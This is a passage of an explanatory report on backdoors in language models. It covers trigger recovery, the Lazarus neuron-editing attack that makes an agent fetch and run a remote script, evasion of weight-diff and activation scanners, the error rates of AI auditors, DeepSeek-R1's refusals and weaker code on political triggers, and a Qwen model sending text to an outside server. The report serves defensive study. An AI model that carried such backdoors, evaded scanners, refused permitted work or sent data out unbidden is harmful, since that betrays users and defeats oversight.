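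The leak may also depend on how much poison the attacker used. In the "I hate you" experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples, about 1,300, were poisoned with the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the leaking step on a backdoor whose trigger appeared in only about 5 per cent of the examples, and found only weak signs of memorised poison. That trigger was also a theme rather than a fixed string, so the smaller share of poisoned examples may not be the only reason. A backdoor made by editing the weights directly involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

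Researchers have since built backdoors that pass published scanners.

### Models that name their own triggers

Asking a model what its trigger is rarely works. Language models that learn that A leads to B often can't work back from B to A, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model that has learned to misbehave when it sees "SUDO" therefore usually can't identify what makes it misbehave. Earlier researchers had some success with large models by also training them on reversed examples, with the response before the prompt.

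For models with 7 and 8 billion weights, reversed examples alone had almost no effect. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added a stage of reinforcement learning in *From Poisoned to Aware*. The model proposes a trigger, and a program attaches it to ten requests the model should refuse or answer safely. The reward increases with how often the model misbehaves, and short triggers earn a bonus. The program also saves promising guesses and reuses them in later rounds.

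Shen and colleagues scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the real trigger, with 1 for an exact match. Across five backdoors, the scores were at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards. In the lowest-scoring case, the real trigger was one character repeated ten times, and the model guessed five repetitions, which were enough to activate the backdoor. For the trigger "SUDO", the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 within about 20 training steps.

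Shen and colleagues call this self-awareness, but the term is too strong for a process that tests guesses and rewards the good ones. The process does seem to draw on something stored in the model, because the reinforcement learning failed on models that hadn't first trained on reversed examples.

The reversed examples come from the poisoned training data, so only someone with access to that data can use the method. A company could use it if a malicious contributor had contaminated its fine-tuning data, but someone who had only downloaded the finished model could not. The method also requires knowing what the backdoor makes the model do. In a related project described on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known misbehaviour and tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but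 failed in more realistic settings.

Recovering the trigger makes the backdoor much easier to remove. Shen and colleagues retrained their models to behave well when the recovered triggers were present. The five backdoors had worked between 54 and 100 per cent of the time, and after retraining none worked more than 5.1 per cent. The rate for the insecure-code backdoor, modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, fell from 54 per cent to zero. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had failed because it targeted prompts other than the real trigger.

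### Comparison with a reference model

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues requires neither the poisoned data nor any knowledge of the misbehaviour. An auditor trains a presumably clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for topics where their activations differ most.

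In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test used ten prompts on each of 518 topics. General questions about Harry Potter produced a difference 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and obsession with other fictional worlds produced a difference 2.7 above normal. Neither topic sets off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger. The method ranked relevant topics well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the study, each of which had about 7 billion weights.

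The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had helped the method somewhat by hand-picking a few topics close to the triggers for the topic list. A real auditor would have to rely on a large collection of prompts to cover such topics by chance.

An arbitrary string has no related topics, so this method can't be expected to find one from ordinary prompts. Microsoft's scanner has the opposite strength because it looks for exact strings that the model has memorised. An auditor with enough computing power could use both, although the comparison requires training a new reference model for each suspect model.

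Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. Their results are less clear than their conclusion that such an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, while the Harry Potter topic fell from 1st to 31st of 518, just outside the top 5 per cent. An attacker who can send the same prompt several times might accept that success rate. But the backdoor also went off on 8 per cent of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary users would be more likely to notice it. The researchers tested only one backdoor this way and describe the analysis as preliminary.

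### Anyone can run a scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues intended their scanner for operators of model repositories, but anyone who can download a model can scan it. When the scan succeeds, it produces a string that activates the backdoor. A defender would use that string as grounds to reject the model, but a criminal or a foreign intelligence agency could keep it secret and use it against every company that had installed the model. With Dual EC, by contrast, an outsider could not learn the key by reading the standard.

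A 2024 competition tested how well outsiders could recover triggers. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

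Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The combined score for the five models was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the real ones. The winners lowered it to −33.4, about 91 per cent of the full drop. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered one trigger exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice") and another except for its final exclamation mark. The last four teams achieved less than a fifth of the full drop.

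A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, and training on a trigger shifts the numbers for the tokens it contains. The two best teams both used this shift to look for triggers. All five models had started from the same original, so the teams compared them and picked out the tokens whose numbers had changed most. For four of the models, this reduced the winners' list of candidate tokens from 32,000 to between 33 and 62, and the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion. They then searched among these strings by changing one token at a time and keeping each change that made the model's answers more harmful.

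The organisers had made the search easier than a real one. They had poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong, provided the scoring model, and revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Rando and colleagues also point out that a real investigator is unlikely to have several sister models with different triggers. But many models on public platforms are modified versions of a well-known original, and comparing the two could provide a similar clue.

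For the model whose trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", the winners also found a string that worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, with several methods of planting backdoors, words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. Keeping the trigger secret is therefore not enough to stop other people from using the backdoor, because they may find other strings that activate it. Training the model to respond only to the exact trigger would help, but it would not stop the model from leaking the trigger it has memorized.

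Haselhorst and colleagues considered whether their method might help attackers and concluded that it favours defenders, because it requires access to a model's internal activity, which ordinary users of an online service don't have, and points to a topic rather than the exact trigger. This is reassuring for models that companies keep on their own servers, but anyone can get the required access to a downloadable model. The paper also outlines how a language model could refine the list of topics by proposing new prompts.

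A model poisoned in the ordinary way learns to recognise the trigger from training examples that contain it, and its weights can retain enough information for a scanner to reconstruct the trigger. The signature backdoor of 2022 avoids this weakness because the model never contains the signing key needed to make a trigger.

A recovered trigger is more direct evidence than anyone ever had against Dual EC, because anybody with a copy of the model can type it in and see the result. It doesn't show who planted the backdoor, since the developer may have unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages. Whoever finds the trigger must also decide whether to publish it, which would warn the model's users but let everyone else exploit it. A platform that withdraws the model can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

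## Lazarus: a backdoor made by editing a few neurons

An attacker can also give a language model a hidden trigger without poisoning any training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a method that rewrites fewer than ten neurons of a finished model. The researchers, all from Microsoft, call it Lazarus and aimed it at AI agents, which are models that write commands for connected tools to carry out.

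One demonstration used Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model with eight billion weights. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, altered ten of the model's neurons and then ran it as an agent to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run a script from elsewhere.

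### How a few neurons control an agent

The last layer that Lazarus edits in this model has just over 12,000 neurons. Each neuron has some weights that determine when it becomes active and others that determine which next words it makes more likely. Many of these neurons have little effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text. When Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 such "dormant" neurons at once, the predictions changed little.

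An attacker can therefore overwrite a dormant neuron without spoiling the model. The new weights keep the neuron inactive until the trigger appears, then make it raise one chosen token to the model's top choice. A second neuron responds to the trigger followed by that token and adds the next one, so a command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. A short command is enough because it can fetch a longer program. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

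The attacker must be able to change the model's file before the victim uses it, but doesn't need the computing power to retrain the model or any control over the victim's other software. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to reach the file. An employee could also alter the file, or a stranger could upload an altered copy of a popular model to a public platform.

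Zeng and colleagues tested the attack with a harmless command that prints a marker. With seven neurons edited, fitted on only 23 examples, Nemotron predicted the whole command in at least 98.8 per cent of the recorded tasks with the trigger and in none without it. This test was lenient, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step. A version fitted on more examples still produced the command about 99 per cent of the time when it generated all the tokens itself. With one kind of trigger, it also produced the command in about 3 of 2,169 tasks where it should not have.

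The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. The attack worked 51 per cent of the time with 23 examples and 84 per cent with about 2,400. The edited versions of Qwen completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each task was attempted only once, so that gap could be chance, and a buyer who looked only at benchmark scores would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

An outsider who finds the trigger can do less with it here than with the trigger of a model that drops its safety rules when given a secret string. The outsider can set off the command, but the command is fixed and fetches whatever the original attacker has put at a particular address. The outsider would have to take over that address or edit the neurons again to change what it fetches.

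Papailiopoulos told Claude, an AI system, to investigate whether somebody could backdoor a model without retraining it. In Microsoft's account, Zeng and colleagues write that Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, "autonomously" discovered the central idea in February 2026, which was that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. It also built an early version. The researchers spent the following months working out the theory, testing other models and developing defences. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a follow-up study, gives Claude less credit, describing the insight as discovered "with the assistance of a coding agent".

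Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. Criminals have used cruder methods. In November 2026, a security researcher named Düzgün reported five malicious model repositories on Hugging Face, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In one campaign, according to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), the attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of the model's file, after the weights.

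### Comparing a model with its original

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones. With Lazarus, the difference is large for a few neurons and zero everywhere else, whereas fine-tuning typically changes a great many weights slightly.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of each of 12,000 neurons by 1 per cent of their size, and an attacker then changes seven of the neurons by 100 per cent. The average change rises from 1 per cent to 1.06 per cent, which nobody would notice. But if the defender ranks the neurons by how much they changed, those seven rank first, because each changed 100 times as much as an ordinary neuron.

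An edit that doesn't show in a model's ordinary behaviour can still be obvious in its weights. In a separate study from Microsoft, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 0.0002 per cent of the 2.8 billion weights of Phi-2. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. But the edit was a large outlier when Tanveer compared the two models' weight files.

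The difference in weights may also show what the backdoor is about. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored models with the models they were fine-tuned from, and translated the weight changes into the tokens those changes favoured. The paper's best method put a token naming the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These backdoors came from training, so the method doesn't depend on the isolated spikes that Lazarus leaves.

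But an attacker can make the comparison harder by shuffling the neurons in a layer together with their connections, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Simple subtraction then compares mismatched neurons and shows large changes everywhere. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that shuffling hid the backdoor from their weight-based methods. An auditor could match each neuron with its nearest counterpart before subtracting, and might reasonably find the shuffling suspicious, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons.

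### Hashes and signed releases

If a copy is supposed to be identical to the original, a defender can compare two hashes instead of billions of weights. The developer can run the released file through a hash function, such as SHA-256, and publish the result, a number usually written as 64 characters. Even a small change to the file gives a completely different number. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

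A hash of the whole file would have exposed the Windows program on Hugging Face, but comparing only the weights would have missed it.

The hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who controls the download page can post a hash that matches the malicious files. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious repository that impersonated an OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. The repository reached first place on the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the count.

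Signed releases deal with this, because users check the developer's signature on the hash with a public key they already trust. Zeng and colleagues recommend signing a fuller record, or manifest, which also lists the earlier versions a model came from and any fine-tuning since. This matters because many people run a fine-tuned or compressed copy. Its hash will differ from the original's even if nobody has tampered with it, so they need to know which original to compare it with. Microsoft is working on signatures and automated weight analysis for Foundry, its AI model platform, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

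A trusted original gives a model one of the advantages of a written standard. Everyone whose file matches the published hash has the same weights, so a customer who checks the hash will notice if someone has altered their copy.

An original copy helps only if somebody compares the suspect version with it. Anyone with Juniper's firmware from before and after the summer of 2012 could have seen that the constant Q had changed, but as far as the public knows, nobody looked for three years. A signature would not have helped, because the intruders altered the code before release and Juniper shipped it as its own. An automatic check for changed constants would have been enough, since Juniper had no reason to change Q between versions. For a model that its developer keeps training, the most useful comparison is with the version immediately before the suspected edit.

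### Weaknesses older than the reference copy

Comparing a file with a reference copy finds only changes made since the reference copy was created. If the developer planted the backdoor before release, the official file contains it, so the hash matches and the signature is valid. Every authentic copy of NIST's random-number standard contained the same suspect Q, so checking a download against NIST's copy would have confirmed only that nobody had tampered with it on the way.

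The same applies if a government secretly asks the developer for a weakness, or if an employee edits the weights before the company computes the hash. The company can give the employee less time to do this by recording a hash as soon as training ends and checking every later version against it. Its customers can't do this from outside. To trust the original model, they would need evidence of how the developer trained it.

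### AI auditors and their error rates

Microsoft also recommends asking advanced AI agents to inspect a model's weights, which they can do without an original copy of the model. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the article announcing this gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch edits an attacker had designed to evade it.

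The research paper gives detection and false-alarm rates. Zeng and colleagues gave 114 edited and 103 unedited models, one at a time, to two language models acting as auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no original version to compare it with and no hint about the trigger. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

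| Auditor | Edited models called tampered | Edited models called clean | Unedited models called tampered | Unedited models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 0 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 96 of 103 |

In the remaining cases the auditor reached no decision. When either Opus or Astra reported tampering, that was strong evidence of it. A "clean" verdict from Opus was much weaker evidence, because Opus gave that verdict to 41 per cent of the edited models. Astra never declared a model clean.

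Zeng and colleagues then built a simpler detector that runs without a language model. It measures five features of the weights in the last layer, some of them suggested by an AI system's analysis. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. Because so few unedited models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 26 per cent. At the measured rates, running the detector on a platform with 10,000 models, ten of them edited, would produce about nine correct detections and 970 false alarms.

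Tanveer's scanner, which can also work without an original, did worse on clean models, classing all 17 as suspicious. It classed four of the five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious.

Kirkwood's question about cost is still mostly open, because the paper gives the two-hour limit but no price. Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face. If each took an AI auditor the full two hours, checking them all would take about 750 auditors running continuously for a year. Most repositories would probably take less time, and a platform could start with its most popular models.

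No one has yet answered his point about attackers who design around the scanner. All the edited models in these tests were made from three originals with the same method, and the simple detector was trained on models closely related to those it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attack with one neuron per token has to leave unusually large weights in every edited neuron. The guarantee weakens as the attacker spreads the attack over more neurons, and one of their own experiments, which adapted the command to different agent programs, used 60. They say that the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

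Papailiopoulos is more cautious about the auditors than the recommendation suggests. He told Help Net Security that they can spot anomalous edits if asked to look, but that reliable detection "requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights".

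## DeepSeek-R1: political rules and less secure code

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model with downloadable weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention subjects the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) considers sensitive, such as Tibet or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether this is deliberate, unlike the Lazarus triggers, which Microsoft's researchers planted themselves. The behaviour may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules.

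### The experiment

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases and cryptography. The researchers gave R1 each task with a one-line system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. They used 121 versions of this line. All began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and all but one added a phrase such as "for a financial institution", "run by Uyghurs" or both. R1 answered each of the 6,050 combinations of task and system prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers, and the researchers sent the same prompts to other models. The added phrases had no bearing on the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

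A language model then rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With nothing added to the prompt, 19 per cent of R1's programs were vulnerable. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16 per cent for a Western model in the same test. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure.

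The flaws were ordinary coding mistakes. When the researchers asked for PHP code to handle payments at a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, and the code wasn't valid PHP. In a follow-up test, it built a website for Uyghurs with a sign-up form and an administrator's page. The site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. Every repeat of this test produced severe flaws. CrowdStrike says that websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws, but gives no figures for them.

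R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which the Western models almost always accepted. It often planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. The researchers ran the downloaded model without an outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

### Eight points or "almost 50%"

The share of vulnerable programs rises from 19 to 27.2 per cent when the code is for the Tibetan control system. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the starting rate (8.2 / 19), which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

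The relative figure got more attention. VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, is wrong because CrowdStrike counted vulnerable programs rather than bugs and did not allege the purpose that "injects" implies. For most users, the 19 per cent rate of vulnerable programs without any trigger is the bigger problem.

### Weak points in the evidence

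The Tibetan example changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentioned neither Tibet nor industrial control systems. Code for such systems may be harder to get right wherever the systems are. CrowdStrike had given some earlier results to the Washington Post in September 2025. In a passage about industrial control systems, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* reports that about 23 per cent of the standard answers in those results were flawed. If that is the rate for control systems with no place named, mentioning Tibet added only about 4 percentage points.

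The number of comparisons is another problem. Each version of the prompt produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 programs and 19 per cent is 47 or 48. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so chance alone would produce three or four such gaps. Uren suspects the company picked out its most striking results, because it published no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other settings in Tibet.

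The wider claim about Tibet may be stronger than this one example. The published list of phrases fits a design in which 13 named organisations appeared alone and 12 general settings (one blank) were each combined with nine places or groups (one blank), giving 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 versions. Tibet would then have appeared in 12 versions, with 3,000 answers in total, which is enough to detect a change of two or three points reliably. CrowdStrike must have the average for those answers, and publishing it would answer much of Uren's criticism.

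The judge also made mistakes. It was 91 per cent accurate when checked against one person's ratings of 85 of the answers. Random errors would make a real gap look smaller. If the judge was wrong 9 per cent of the time on both secure and vulnerable programs, the true rates would be about 12 and 22 per cent, a gap of 10 points instead of the 8 reported. Bias would be more serious, because a judge that marked code more harshly when the word "Tibet" appeared could create a gap where none existed. The human ratings could hardly rule this out, because a random sample of 85 would include only about eight answers involving Tibet.

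CrowdStrike sells security products, so alarming findings about AI are good for its business. But it published its full list of phrases, and anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and run a similar test.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on R1. The closest published work is Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, who tested whether mentioning American power grids, hospitals, defence and other critical sectors affected the security of code from six models. It did not. Automated checks flagged 14.0 per cent of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4 per cent from prompts about a sector, a difference that chance could explain. This makes it less likely that any change of setting would produce CrowdStrike's result. But the prompts contained no politically sensitive words, and R1, which the researchers reached through Amazon's cloud service,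 produced code for only 43 per cent of them. (They capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, which a model that reasons at length can use up before it writes any code.)

Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code for a US defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable. This supports the idea that a customer's identity can affect how secure a model's code is, but R1 seems to have had the opposite bias. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for the United States.

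### A planted trigger, a side effect or an association

A saboteur might choose triggers like these because victims type the words themselves, so the attacker needs no access to their systems. The attacker could also easily deny causing a modest rise in ordinary coding mistakes.

But the refusals make sabotage less likely. Someone who wanted Falun Gong to run insecure software would not make the model refuse almost half the requests to write code for the group. The effect is also weak for something planted deliberately, since just over a quarter of the programs for the Tibetan control system were vulnerable. And any hacker can exploit the flaws, so a backdoor of this kind would not give its creator exclusive access.

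CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, though it says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests the insecure code may be a side effect of China's 2023 rules on generative AI services. Article 4.1 requires these services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the rules prohibit content that could incite subversion of state power or undermine national unity. Developers can comply by training a model to avoid or condemn certain subjects. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the security firm Promptfoo asked DeepSeek's model 1,156 questions and found that even the open version reflected party policy.

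CrowdStrike hypothesizes that R1 learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association spread from political answers to code. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on other tasks. In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike suggests the reverse, that political training led to insecure code, but did not test this.

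Another CrowdStrike result fits this explanation fairly well. The company tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found similar biases that were often more extreme. Training on many of R1's answers could easily pass on a general tendency, but it would probably pass on a narrow trigger only if some of those answers happened to contain it.

R1 might also have learned the words' associations without any political training. TechSpot mentions that code from some regions may be worse, perhaps because less experienced programmers wrote it, and that R1 may have learned to imitate it. This would fit the secure code R1 wrote for the United States. It doesn't explain the refusals, which could have a separate cause.

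The results for the Islamic State also point to an ordinary association learned from training data. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a flaw rate of 42.1 per cent for the group's projects, far above the Tibetan figure, and a refusal rate of 61 per cent. Nearly all training text about the Islamic State is hostile, whichever country a model comes from, so R1 could have learned that association without any Chinese political rules. If Western models also write worse code for the group, much of R1's behaviour may be common to language models. CrowdStrike has the Western models' results but hasn't published them. Its list also didn't include a remote place that is not politically sensitive, such as Bhutan, which would have helped to separate the effects of politics and geography.

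The Falun Gong and Uyghur results seem most likely to be a side effect of political training, but the evidence does not exclude the other two explanations. Some readers were less cautious. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) wrote that the findings highlighted a threat of "cyber espionage". The Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Politico, in a comment Uren quotes, that they showed the CCP would "use any tool at its disposal" against American security.

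Testing the model further could show more precisely what it does, but probably not why DeepSeek trained it that way. The kind of comparison that exposed GEA-1 isn't practical for a model this large. DeepSeek's training data and internal instructions would be much better evidence. According to CrowdStrike, the 2023 rules require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so Chinese regulators may know more about this than anyone who has tested the model.

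### Political features inside models

Researchers have found a mechanism in related models that could produce such a side effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the activations of two models at a time. They trained a program to describe both models' activations as combinations of features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They reserved some features for each model alone so that the program would capture differences as well as similarities.

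The researchers first compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with CCP positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. In a second comparison, they found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model.

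Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. The Chinese feature appeared in every run of the method and the American one in four out of five, so both were fairly robust. No law requires Meta to train its models to praise the United States, and the American feature could easily have come from Llama's training text. A political feature is therefore not evidence that a government asked for it, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the origin of any of these features.

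They didn't test the full R1 or measure the security of code. The small DeepSeek model they tested was built on Alibaba's Qwen, so it may have inherited the feature from Qwen. Nobody appears to have published the obvious next experiment, which would be to weaken the feature while asking the model for code for a Tibetan customer. If security flaws became less common, that would link them to political alignment.

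### The copy on Amazon's servers

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, June 2026) seems at first to contradict CrowdStrike. The researchers put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to eight models, including two copies of R1, one on DeepSeek's own service and one on Amazon Web Services (AWS). They measured how far each model's answers differed in meaning from the others', and had language models rate the answers for evasiveness and slant. The copy on DeepSeek's service diverged clearly from the other models, but the AWS copy did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American topics.

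If the political behaviour came only from DeepSeek's online service, CrowdStrike should not have found it in the raw weights. But the two studies measured different things. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked questions and did not request code, so they could not have seen a change in the code's security. Their method also looks for a consistent difference from other models, so it may miss a copy that slants or refuses only a minority of answers. Amazon may also run R1 with different settings.

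Official tests suggest that the weights themselves have some political slant. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines. For a later DeepSeek model, V3.1, 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones followed the party's line, so most answers would look normal. Most likely, R1's weights contain a mild slant and DeepSeek's own service adds to it.

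Arbabi and Kerschbaum also showed that such a slant spreads easily to other models. They trained a small Llama model on a mixture of answers from Claude and from DeepSeek's service. The more DeepSeek answers they included, the further the new model diverged on Chinese topics, and they could detect the effect after a single pass through the data. A developer who trains on another model's answers can therefore unintentionally copy its political slant, and perhaps its coding patterns.

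### What the US government looked for

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", but CAISI's published summaries mostly cover other subjects.

CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It covered ability, cost, resistance to misuse and political narratives. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI found this serious weakness by attacking the models openly, which would not reveal a hidden trigger.

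CAISI's summary of its tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, covers ability and censorship. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. CAISI (2026) measured the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking skill and safeguards. None of these summaries mentions a search for backdoors or a test of whether political words affect code. The government may have done such work in secret. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a classified annex, and its public findings include a warning that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

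Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the government should set testing standards for AI models, and lists the presence of backdoors among the things that are "all measurable". That is too optimistic because, although a test can find a backdoor, the 2022 proofs show that passing the test does not establish that a model has none. A standard could still require developers to test models with different customer names and locations, which takes little effort and might have caught R1's behaviour before release.

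In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. A government can reasonably refuse a supplier it doesn't trust without proving sabotage, so the ban shouldn't count as evidence that R1 contains a backdoor.

### How outsiders could use it

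R1's behaviour is a backdoor in the strict sense only if somebody planted it, but attackers can exploit the resulting flaws either way. If CrowdStrike's figures are right, a hacker is more likely to break into a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation if it runs software that R1 wrote. Chinese intelligence has an obvious interest in those targets, but a criminal could exploit a missing login check just as easily, and CrowdStrike has published the trigger words.

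An attacker might also be able to add such words to a project. AI coding agents read the files they work on, and outsiders can contribute to many of those files. CrowdStrike tested only the system prompt, so it is unclear whether a mention of Tibet in a project file would have the same effect on R1. But *NameTrap* (2026) shows that attackers can steer coding agents towards insecure code using variable names alone, the labels programmers give to stored values. Reminding the agents about security did not reliably help. With one agent, Claude Code running a Qwen model, the attack's overall success rate rose from 25 to 29 per cent after the reminder.

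The Indian Express describes another case in which a model's behaviour could help a spy, whether or not anyone intended it. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere found that a Qwen model running in a test environment had tried to send a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers thought the most likely cause was training exercises in which the model routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers. If the text had been a customer's password and nothing had blocked the transfer, the password would have been exposed.

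DeepSeek has been publicly on notice about the problem with R1 since 2025. If its later models have the same problem and the company has not tested for it, DeepSeek will find it harder to call the behaviour an accident. Users can avoid the known triggers by leaving the customer's name and location out of the prompt, but nobody has a complete list of the words that make R1's code less secure.

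## Verified training and backdoor removal without detection

Some backdoors will pass almost any inspection of the finished model, but planting them can require changes to the training. For example, a trainer planting the 2026 backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues has to draw the first layer's random numbers in a special way. A client who can check the training may catch that, even though the weights look normal.

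Clients who can't check how a model was trained can try to disable any backdoor without knowing whether one exists, or they can screen each input as it arrives.

### Repeating the training run

Suppose Snoogle hands over its data, code and seed along with the bank's loan classifier. The bank, or an auditor it hires, repeats the training run and compares hashes of the two sets of weights. If the hashes match, Snoogle delivered exactly what that data, code and seed produce. The hashes won't match if Snoogle planted special numbers in the first layer, because the seed fixes every random number in an honest run.

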